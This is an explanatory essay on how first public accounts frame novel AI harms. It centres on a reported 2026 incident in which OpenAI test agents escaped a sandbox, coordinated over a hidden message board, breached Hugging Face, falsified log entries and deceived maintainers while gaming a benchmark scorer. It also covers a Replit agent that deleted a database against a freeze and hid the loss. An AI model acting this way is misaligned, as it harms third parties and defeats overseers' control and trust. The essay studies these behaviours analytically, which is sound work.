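# How the public and experts first explain a new kind of harm caused by AI

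## What does it mean to frame a harm, and when is an AI harm new?

A first account is a public explanation of a harm, given before any investigation with access to the evidence has reported. Company spokespeople, ministers, journalists, academics and people posting online all give first accounts, often within hours. After a house fire or a train derailment, they can draw on a long record of similar cases. But artificial intelligence (AI) systems can fail, and people can misuse them, in ways that have little or no precedent.

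As of October 2026, there is no mass-casualty event that experts agree an autonomous AI system caused. Evidence about how people would explain one has to come from smaller AI incidents, failures of older automated systems, disasters without AI, experiments and government exercises. Some explanations recur across these sources: that someone or something was irrational, that nobody could have foreseen or can understand the event, or that an outsider did it. Communication researchers and political scientists were studying such explanations long before AI systems could do much damage, and what follows relies mainly on two of their concepts, the frame and the causal story.

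### Frames and causal stories

A speaker frames an event by picking out some facts about it and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable than the rest. In *Framing*, Robert Entman (1993) wrote that frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a single text may do only some of these. His example was American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war, which treated civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and support for the other side as the remedy.

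In a hypothetical case, a hospital lets an AI system set the doses on its infusion pumps, the machines that feed drugs into patients' veins. One night the pumps give overdoses that kill forty patients. By morning the hospital knows that the commands came from the AI system, but almost nothing else. Four people speak to the press.

| First account | Fact the speaker picks out | Culprit | Moral judgement | Remedy |
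|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An accident" | A software update the evening before | Nobody | Misfortune | Repair the fault, compensate the families |
| "Sabotage" | Failed logins from abroad | An intruder | A crime, perhaps an act of war | Arrests, retaliation, better network defences |
| "Negligent design" | The pumps had no fixed upper limit on doses | The maker, perhaps also the hospital | Carelessness | Lawsuits, recalls, safety rules |
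| "The machine chose to" | A line in the system's log about freeing beds | The AI system | Malice or indifference | Shut down this system and others like it |

Every fact in the second column could be true. Entman thought that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. For example, a reader who hears only about the failed logins has no particular reason to ask about dose limits.

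His best-known evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble, but when the same programme was described as letting 400 die, 22 per cent did. The experiment applies only partly to the hospital, because its two descriptions were logically equivalent, whereas the four speakers at the hospital each stress a different side of the story. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, calls the first kind equivalence framing and the second emphasis framing. "Sabotage" and "accident" are also rival claims of fact, and an investigation can show that one of them is wrong. Graves-Sandriman also reports other scholars'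 complaint that definitions of framing based on salience are "too loose to have practical value". Identifying the problem, cause, judgement and remedy in each account partly guards against that looseness.

Deborah Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) deals with the causal part of a frame. People tolerate misfortunes they attribute to fate but demand action on those they attribute to human conduct, so much of politics consists of moving events from one category to the other. Stone sorted causal stories by whether the action was purposeful or unguided and whether anyone intended the result. Her table is shown below, with the hospital's pumps as the example.

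| | Intended result | Unintended result |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | *Intentional:* an intruder reprogrammed the pumps in order to kill | *Inadvertent:* the maker left out a dose limit to speed up treatment, and patients died |
| **Unguided action** | *Mechanical:* the pumps carried out a lethal rule that someone had programmed into them | *Accidental:* a chance fault corrupted the doses |

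*Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of an open textbook on public administration, uses cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm as an example of an intentional cause. Its example of an inadvertent cause is an American school law that was meant to close achievement gaps but pushed art, music and history aside by stressing reading and mathematics. The chapter also describes how Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 led to two causal stories, one about a person and one about a machine. A person made the original mistake, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

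"The machine chose to" does not properly fit anywhere in Stone's table. Her mechanical causes have no will of their own and carry out what people designed, programmed or trained them to do. Saying that the machine chose puts it in the intentional cell, where Stone had people and groups, and leaves the maker and the hospital out of the explanation. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, object that AI systems lack the capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair that responsibility requires, and that treating them as responsible excuses designers and institutions. Their argument concerns moral responsibility, and investigators would still have to establish whether a person specified the lethal act or the system arrived at it while pursuing something else.

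Wording alone may shift some blame. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes an experiment very close to the hospital case. In it, 122 students read that a language model called "Dr. A.I." had given dangerous advice that put many patients in hospital. One version of the text made the AI the grammatical agent, and the other made it an instrument. Average ratings of responsibility did not differ between the versions. Overall, the company scored 70 out of 100, the AI 49 and the patients 43. A more detailed analysis found that the agent wording raised the AI's rating among participants with little experience of AI (p = 0.032) and lowered the company's (p = 0.036). Both p-values are just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the results are best read as a small effect.

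How much people blame the company also depends on how researchers ask. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, a summary of experiments by Joo, reports that participants blamed the company less when the AI was human-like, but only if they had to divide blame between the parties rather than rate each one separately. Newspapers and legislators still describe AI as an agent. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* cites headlines in which AI systems "lie" and "scheme", and laws in which tools "make" consequential decisions.

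### What makes a harm new

A harm is new to the degree that it lacks an accepted category, a body with the duty to investigate it, and an agreed test of what caused it. Overdoses from infusion pumps are an old kind of harm, and in most countries a coroner or a medical regulator would investigate them. An overdose that an AI system chose as a means to some end of its own would be a new kind. A medical regulator might have the right to examine the pump but not the AI model, which may belong to another company that also keeps the logs. The first explanation people give can then determine who investigates. Calling the overdose sabotage brings in the police and the intelligence services, who will look for an intruder, while calling it an accident brings in engineers, who will look for a fault.

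The missing test of cause is the hardest of the three to supply. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) points out that this is difficult to prove for AI systems because they pass through the hands of many firms and people. Even before proof, someone has to choose which of many contributing factors to call the cause. The hospital patients would have lived without the AI system, but they would also have lived if there had been a dose limit, if the hospital had not bought the pumps, or if the night shift had been better staffed. All four factors pass the test. The paper sees the same problem in the lawsuits over two American teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025 after forming intense attachments to chatbots. The families blame the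 chatbots and are suing the companies, though one could also ask about parental oversight and about the authorities whose job is to protect minors.

Responsibility can still be assigned despite this. Killoran and Park note that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace every step either, yet people are still responsible for the decisions they made in design, deployment and oversight.

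### Agents, users and institutions

A large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, produces text. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to software tools, so that it can run programs, send messages or move money over many steps without a human approving each one. Before release, developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from the outside world. Sandboxes can fail. In July 2026, AI agents broke out during a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. The term covers both a lapse of a few minutes and a permanent loss, so a speaker who uses it after an incident should say which one they mean.

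An AI agent may cause harm unprompted, or a person may use it as a weapon. Carro and Lagnado tested how lay people judge these cases. They gave about 160 British and American participants one of three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate the human user and the AI as causes from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user 82 and the AI 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. They were almost the same, at 48 and 78, when the AI had also set the goal itself, to gain influence.

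The participants distinguished sharply between crimes a human had ordered and crimes no human had ordered, but barely distinguished between an AI that chose bad means and one that had a bad goal. The second distinction matters a great deal to an investigator, because an agent that misread a harmless request needs a different repair from one that sought power. In further experiments, Carro and Lagnado found that participants rated a human as more causal than an AI that did the same thing, and that adding the developer to the story lowered the user's rating but did not change the AI's.

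Harm by an institution that relies on automation fits none of the three stories. Killoran and Park discuss a 2023 class action against UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, whose algorithm nH Predict allegedly denied elderly patients care that their physicians had approved. The plaintiffs allege that the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. If the plaintiffs are right, the harm came from a routine, without the algorithm slipping out of anyone's control or anyone giving it a criminal order. A routine is hard to cast as the villain when people first explain a harm.

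### Irrationality, incomprehensibility and blaming others

An irrationality narrative attributes the harm to madness, panic or malfunctioning judgement. The supposedly irrational party may be the machine ("the system went haywire"), its user ("the nurse panicked and pressed the wrong override") or the public ("this is hysteria about a technical fault"). Unlike someone who says "the machine chose to", a speaker who gives this account implies that the conduct had no reasons worth looking for. That can be badly misleading. If the hospital had told its AI system to keep reported pain as low as possible, ever larger doses of painkiller would result from the system following that instruction, not from a malfunction.

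In an incomprehensibility narrative, the speaker says that nobody could have foreseen the event, or that nobody can explain it. These claims often appear together but need different evidence. An engineer's memo from the year before warning about dose limits would refute the first claim, and a successful reconstruction of the night would refute the second. Audiences are ready to accept such claims. Graves-Sandriman cites a study of German news in which the AI "black box" was already a frame. Killoran and Park treat the public's statement "I don't know how it works" as useful evidence that a company has explained its system badly. The company itself can use the same words as a defence.

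Attribution to others means naming an operator, a victim, a user or an enemy as the cause, rather than the system or its makers. The pump's maker might say that the night nurse should have been watching, or that a hostile state broke in. Such accounts are sometimes correct, since nurses make mistakes and hospitals suffer cyberattacks. Institutions also shift blame onto the system. Killoran and Park warn of organisations that answer a complaint by saying that the algorithm made the decision.

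### How far the evidence carries

Smaller AI incidents are the closest match because companies, reporters and officials have had to explain what a real AI system did. But most of these incidents involved no mass death, so they provide little evidence of how widespread grief and fear would affect the first accounts. The company under suspicion also tends to hold the records.

Older automated systems, such as those in aircraft and medical devices, have killed people, and official investigators have examined the wreckage and the data. Researchers can therefore compare the first explanations of these accidents with the official findings. But these machines followed rules that engineers had written, and few people would seriously suggest that an autopilot had aims of its own. Lessons from these cases about blaming the operator should therefore apply fairly well to an AI disaster, but lessons about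 blaming the machine should apply much less.

Disasters without AI provide examples on a scale that the AI cases lack. After an epidemic, an explosion or a terrorist attack, officials speak before the dead have been counted and while the public fears worse to come. They would face the same pressures after an AI disaster, but the suspects would also include the AI system, which cannot be arrested and whose denials would not be believable.

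Experiments can isolate a single influence, such as a change of wording, which is impossible in a real disaster. But their participants read short invented stories and have nothing at stake. Carro and Lagnado also told their participants exactly what the user and the AI had each done, which nobody knows after a real disaster. Results like these are better evidence of which way people lean than of how strongly.

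Government exercises, in which officials play through a scripted crisis, come closer to that uncertainty. They can show whom officials suspect and what powers they ask for when they have few facts. But the scriptwriter has already chosen the cause and no families are waiting for an answer, so an exercise is weak evidence of how the public would react.

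## How was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face first explained?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an intruder took over some of the servers behind Hugging Face. On 21 July the public learned that the intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing. The attack injured nobody, but it is good evidence of how rival explanations form and how well they last. People published their explanations on known dates, and two long reports based on the agents' records came out on 26 August.

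### An attacker nobody could identify

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first account of the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Its staff had used their own AI tools to spot the attack and reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. They had closed the vulnerability, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. They did not know which AI model had powered the agents, and they named no suspect.

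In its notice, Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" and an "adversary", and matched the event to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting. It considered whether the AI model involved was a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. Both possibilities suggest an outsider with a criminal purpose. The notice did not raise the possibility that an AI company had lost control of its own test.

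The trade press described the attack in the same way. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* repeated the question of which kind of model "the attackers" had used. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an unnamed attacker on 20 July, the day OpenAI began to realise that the agents were its own.

Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's request from a hacker's. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, and its notice recommended that other defenders have one ready. That advice did not depend on who the attacker was, and this part of the first account needed no correction later.

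### "Unprecedented" and "rogue"

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and had loosened their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped the sandbox, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke in to get them.

OpenAI's statement contains all four of Entman's parts of a frame, though the moral judgement is hard to find. OpenAI described the problem as an "unprecedented cyber incident" and attributed it to the models having become "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. As a remedy, it promised tighter containment and monitoring, and urged other organisations to use AI models, including its own, to find their weaknesses before attackers did. OpenAI did not apologise in the statement, whereas Hugging Face had apologised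 to its users five days earlier for any disruption.

News outlets preferred the word "rogue", as in BBC News' *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack* (2026) and Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) for the German broadcaster DW. Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026), in *Scientific American*, added that the agent "ran amok". A day later, AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "blamed rogue AI models".

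All four attributed the idea to OpenAI, but OpenAI's statement does not contain the word "rogue". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the event a "significant security incident". A reader who saw only the headlines would have thought OpenAI had said that its AI rebelled.

The statement did make the word an easy choice, because the models are the subject of almost every sentence in its account of the attack. They identify, infer, search and gain access. But such wording shifted blame only slightly in the "Dr. A.I." experiment, and the journalists may just have wanted one short word for "did something its makers had not intended".

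### The rival readings of the first week

By 22 July, experts were disputing whether OpenAI's agent had gone "rogue", a question Stokel-Walker (2026) put to several of them in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word if it meant that the agent had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. He said that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

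Oliver Buckley of Loughborough University took a view closer to Woodward's. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, he said that the model had not gone rogue "in the sci-fi sense" and had treated the internet as one more obstacle. Like Woodward and Hobbhahn, he saw no malice. Woodward and Hobbhahn disagreed over whether OpenAI's instructions, which it had not published, covered what the agents did.

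Other critics focused on how OpenAI ran the test. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that it seemed neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who had worked at Meta, called the testing itself normal but thought that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world. Willison (2026) called the attack accidental in the title of *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. In Stone's terms, he described an inadvertent cause, because OpenAI ran the test on purpose but did not intend the result.

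Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher in Bavaria, thought the word "rogue" shifted blame away from the companies. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he paraphrased their message as "it's not us to blame, it's the model", and suggested that reporters on deadline would repeat a good story from a press release. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told the same outlet that OpenAI had been reckless and was now using that as marketing. Heather Ceylan, head of security at the software company Box, noticed that both firms came out looking good, OpenAI as the responsible adult and Hugging Face as the champion of openness.

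John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made the publicity argument most fully. In Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*, he described the announcement as part of a campaign that began in 2019, when OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. He argued that the campaign openly presents the technology as dangerous, which implies that it is powerful and therefore deserves investment and special treatment from regulators. The newspaper went further and described the attack as "automated vulnerability scans".

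Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, objected to the idea that the attack was staged, because Hugging Face had announced the breach five days before OpenAI said anything. OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face's help to stage a stunt, and Hugging Face had already gone to the police. This is a good argument against staging, but it doesn't address Thickstun's narrower complaint about how OpenAI presented the event. A Platformer column of 28 July also argued against playing the event down, and quoted a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether those episodes were linked to the attack.

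Many people called the attack a wake-up call or a warning shot, but they did not all mean the same thing. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, used the phrase about cybersecurity. According to *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says it is 'a wake-up call'* (2026), the University of Hong Kong's summary of his BBC interview, he expected such attacks to become common and thought that most firms had not noticed. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, used it in a post that Legal Insurrection quoted, but he was concerned about where AI development as a whole was heading.

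An article in Fortune (2026) on 22 July raised the question of whether the attack was the "Three Mile Island for AI" that would push policymakers to act. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the attack exposed a blind spot in AI policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) addressed both defenders and policymakers, and named hospitals and public utilities among the possible next victims. The phrase "wake-up call" conveyed alarm without identifying a cause, so people who blamed a weak sandbox could use it as easily as people who blamed the model.

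### What changed before the reports

The companies had begun to revise their accounts by the end of July. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on OpenAI to release the agents' records for researchers to study. The Indian Express (2026) reproduced his post and noted that the attack had been widely described as AI going rogue, though Delangue put "rogue" in quotation marks.

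On 28 July, OpenAI added corrections to its statement. The model it had called "pre-release" was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. The agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI dated these additions and left the original text in place, so readers can see what it had believed a week earlier.

Hugging Face's view of the attacker had also softened. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was fairly cautiously mapping what it could do. Fortune (2026) reported his remark on 29 July, less than two weeks after the company had warned of an adversary.

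### What the August reports found

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI, published an investigation that OpenAI had invited them to carry out, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The first surprise was the number of agents, since headlines in July had mentioned only an agent or a model. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating through an improvised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of the research prototype, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands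 on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

The investigators also read the agents' instructions. Each agent was to attack its practice target through one specified weakness and would fail if it used any other route. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete that way. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

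Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined the attack anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, they did so because they believed the shared research on cheating would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the results. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents had learned in training to cooperate and may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, but the investigators did not test this.

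The two reports give different motives. In July, OpenAI said that the models were trying to get the test's answers, and its August report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them too. On this account, hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers to get past a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on.

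Their explanation is more persuasive because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the answers kept attacking. It also means the claim people repeated most confidently in July, that the AI had hacked a company to steal the answers to its exam, was at best incomplete.

Both reports have serious limits. The outside team had three people, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine. Fortune (2026) gave it as 7 to 13 July, while the investigators give 26 June to 13 July and say nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

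They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They also admit that, while drafting and editing, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

The records were so long that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI had fuller access than the outside team, but it was investigating itself. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings.

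### When OpenAI knew

Press and company accounts in July gave different impressions of when OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally. A week later, Axios relayed a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI had noticed nothing until after someone had notified the FBI. OpenAI's technical report largely reconciles these accounts by describing how staff saw parts of the problem long before they understood all of it.

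OpenAI saw the first signs in May, when agents in training were leaving one another notes. Around 26 May, an internal team observed both the notes and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in the ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, patched it and resumed its tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp the importance of the messages between agents.

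OpenAI did not realise from any of this that it had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July it received an alert about agents inside its own systems but did not connect it to the attack. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) called this his favourite detail of the affair.

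OpenAI therefore had evidence of the dangerous behaviour from late May, and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July. Reuters' sources were right about the attack itself, which Hugging Face had reported to law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI's claim that it made the discovery internally was true of the alert on 19 July. But the activity that triggered that alert was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face, so readers of the first statement could easily have given OpenAI more credit than it had earned.

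### How the first accounts fared

| First account | Who gave it | What fits the August findings | What does not fit, or remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside attacker was using AI | Hugging Face | AI agents ran the intrusion without human direction | They came from an AI company's own test |
| Hyperfocused models went to extremes to pass a test | OpenAI | Passing the test was the original aim | Some agents risked failing in order to help others |
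| The AI went rogue | BBC News, DW and others | The agents knew they were exceeding their task | No sign that they wanted to do damage for its own sake |
| The AI did as OpenAI asked | Woodward | OpenAI had asked for hacking | The instructions ruled out this kind of hacking |
| OpenAI contained and monitored the test badly | Casper, Saxe | Staff had warnings in May, June and July | Nothing so far |
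| OpenAI moved the blame to its model | Klingebiel | The first statement left out the earlier warnings | "Rogue" was not in OpenAI's statement, and OpenAI later published its own lapses |
| It was mainly publicity | Thickstun | Neither report examined OpenAI's motives | The breach was real and deep |
| It was a wake-up call | Wolf, Bengio | Similar behaviour had already arisen in training | The value of a warning depends on what people do next |

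Casper and Saxe's explanations held up best. They spoke a day after the admission, with little information, and said only what the escape itself implied: a test that reaches another company's servers needs stronger containment and closer monitoring. They made no claim about the model's motives. Most of the weaker accounts added a motive, either the model's or the company's, that nobody could check in July.

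OpenAI's findings give Woodward's view some support. The agents broke their instructions, but in a sense they were doing what OpenAI had rewarded them for. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some models for cheating, and that both cheating and probing of forbidden systems had increased as training went on.

The phrase "without malice" also needs qualifying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a misleading description. Wijk and colleagues call this behaviour "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive". Carreira may be right that the agent's purpose was not to break things, but the agents were willing to deceive people to achieve their goal.

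"Ran amok" is the hardest phrase to defend, because the agents assigned tasks to one another and agreed on rules to avoid getting in one another's way. Investigators could follow the agents' reasoning, although it was based on a false belief about the scorer.

### "Rogue" and human error

At the end of August, attention moved from the agents to the people in charge of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the signals that the company had missed or failed to act on. Two days later, IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* interpreted OpenAI's report as describing a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between a model's behaviour and its makers' intentions, as much as a failure of security. OpenAI also changed its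 own wording, from describing the models as "hyperfocused" on their task in July to describing their actions as "misaligned" with it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The attack involved both "rogue" agents, in Hobbhahn's sense, and "human error", so the second explanation does not replace the first. "Rogue" refers to the difference between what the agents did and what OpenAI intended, while "human error" refers to what OpenAI's staff did or neglected to do. Both count as causes under the but-for test that courts use. The agents would not have attacked Hugging Face if they had kept to the permitted method, and they could not have done so if OpenAI had kept its tests switched off after 5 July.

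The labels "rogue" and "human error" conflict in their stronger senses. Some people take "rogue" to mean that the machine escaped from a careful company, which the warnings from May onwards refute. Others take "human error" to mean that somebody made a mistake while the model worked normally, which is also wrong because the agents knowingly broke their instructions. The label also tends to focus attention on the on-call staff of 27 June, although other people had chosen to restart the tests and others had trained the prototype to be highly persistent.

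The label people emphasise affects what they try to repair. Better isolation would be enough if the trouble lay in the sandbox, but if it lay in the model, the same behaviour could reappear wherever the model works. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of its public products cut such behaviour to less than one per cent of its level in the research tests. This suggests that the conditions people choose matter a great deal, but the experiments are the company's own, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them.

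OpenAI said the attack resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. "Unexpected" seems wrong for the last two, because OpenAI had deliberately trained the prototype for persistence and some of its staff had seen the messages in May.

Other incidents are relevant to whether the confluence was rare. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face as separate from incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. "Separate" could mean that the agents had no contact with one another or that the incidents had no common cause. The incidents could share a cause even if the agents had no contact. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message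 boards, but whether there was a wider pattern was outside their agreed scope.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was alarmed despite the evidence of human failings. Writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning. Her alarm makes most sense if the fault was partly in the agents. A badly built sandbox can explain how agents got out of one company's test, but if agents from several companies try to get out of differently built sandboxes, their attempts must have another cause.

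## When is a harm put down to irrationality, and whose?

In July 2026, a reporter wrote that an AI agent "ran amok", explaining a harm by the agent's loss of reason. Others attribute the loss of reason to the person using the AI, or to the public reacting to it. These explanations are easy to give before the facts are known, because they don't require knowing what anyone was trying to do.

### "Unhinged" and "panicked" machines

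Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Pringle (2023) reported in *Fortune* that within a week users were complaining of "unhinged" messages. The chatbot got the year wrong and argued with people who corrected it. In a conversation of more than two hours, it told a *New York Times* writer that it loved him. Headlines used words associated with mental breakdown, as in WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) and Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023).

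Microsoft instead explained that the model could lose track of which question it was answering in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft also said that the model tended to reply in the tone of the user's messages, which Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* describes as the more interesting point. Microsoft then limited each session to five exchanges so that the model "won't get confused", according to a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

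The company had an interest in making the fault look narrow, and its remark that users could "provoke" the chatbot moved some of the blame to them. But its explanation that long sessions caused the trouble could be tested, since shorter sessions should then have less of it. Long sessions may not account for everything, because a user can ask for the date in a first message. Nobody could test "unhinged" in this way, because the word doesn't identify anything an engineer could change.

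In July 2025, an AI agent put a harm it had caused down to its own irrationality. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an app with the agent, which was made by the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said that it also made up reports and user data to hide the loss. When he pressed it for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". Tom's Hardware quoted those words under a headline about an agent going rogue. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the tool had apologised. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) accused it of telling "fibs galore".

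The agent told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data, but Replit did recover them, according to an interview with the company's chief executive quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. So the agent was wrong about a database it had been working on for days. Its claim to have panicked is much harder to check than its claim about the data, and there is less reason to believe it.

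### What a model's confession is worth

A language model answers "Why did you do that?" as it answers any other question, by producing text that fits the conversation so far, which by then includes the damage and the user's accusation. The model has also learned from much human writing in which people who break something under pressure say they panicked. It could easily produce the word "panicked" whether or not anything resembling panic happened when it ran the command. Models may have some access to their own internal workings, but a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model used it.

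Microsoft's point about tone also applies here. A furious user is likely to get a contrite reply, while a user who calmly asks which permissions allowed the deletion may get an answer about permissions from the same model.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had better evidence. They read what the agents wrote while working, before anyone had accused the agents of anything, and could compare it with the commands the agents ran. The investigators still had to allow for entries the agents had falsified.

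A causal explanation of the Replit deletion would start with a log that the agent could not edit, showing each command in order. An investigator would also need the exact text the model was processing at the time of the deletion, to see whether it still included the instruction to freeze after nine days of work. The investigator would then rerun the task many times, changing one thing at a time. If the deletions stop when the instruction is repeated just before each command, the agent had probably lost track of it. If they continue, the investigator would have to look for another cause, perhaps in what the training rewarded.

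Even without these tests, the deletion proves that the agent had permission to delete the live database. The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. Someone who accepts the explanation that "it panicked" will want a calmer agent, even though the permission to delete the database could be removed that day.

### "AI psychosis"

From 2025, journalists also gave chatbot users a diagnosis, using "AI psychosis" for cases in which delusions appeared or grew during long conversations with a chatbot. Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, often through delusions, which are beliefs that the person keeps despite any evidence against them. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* recounts that the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to them.

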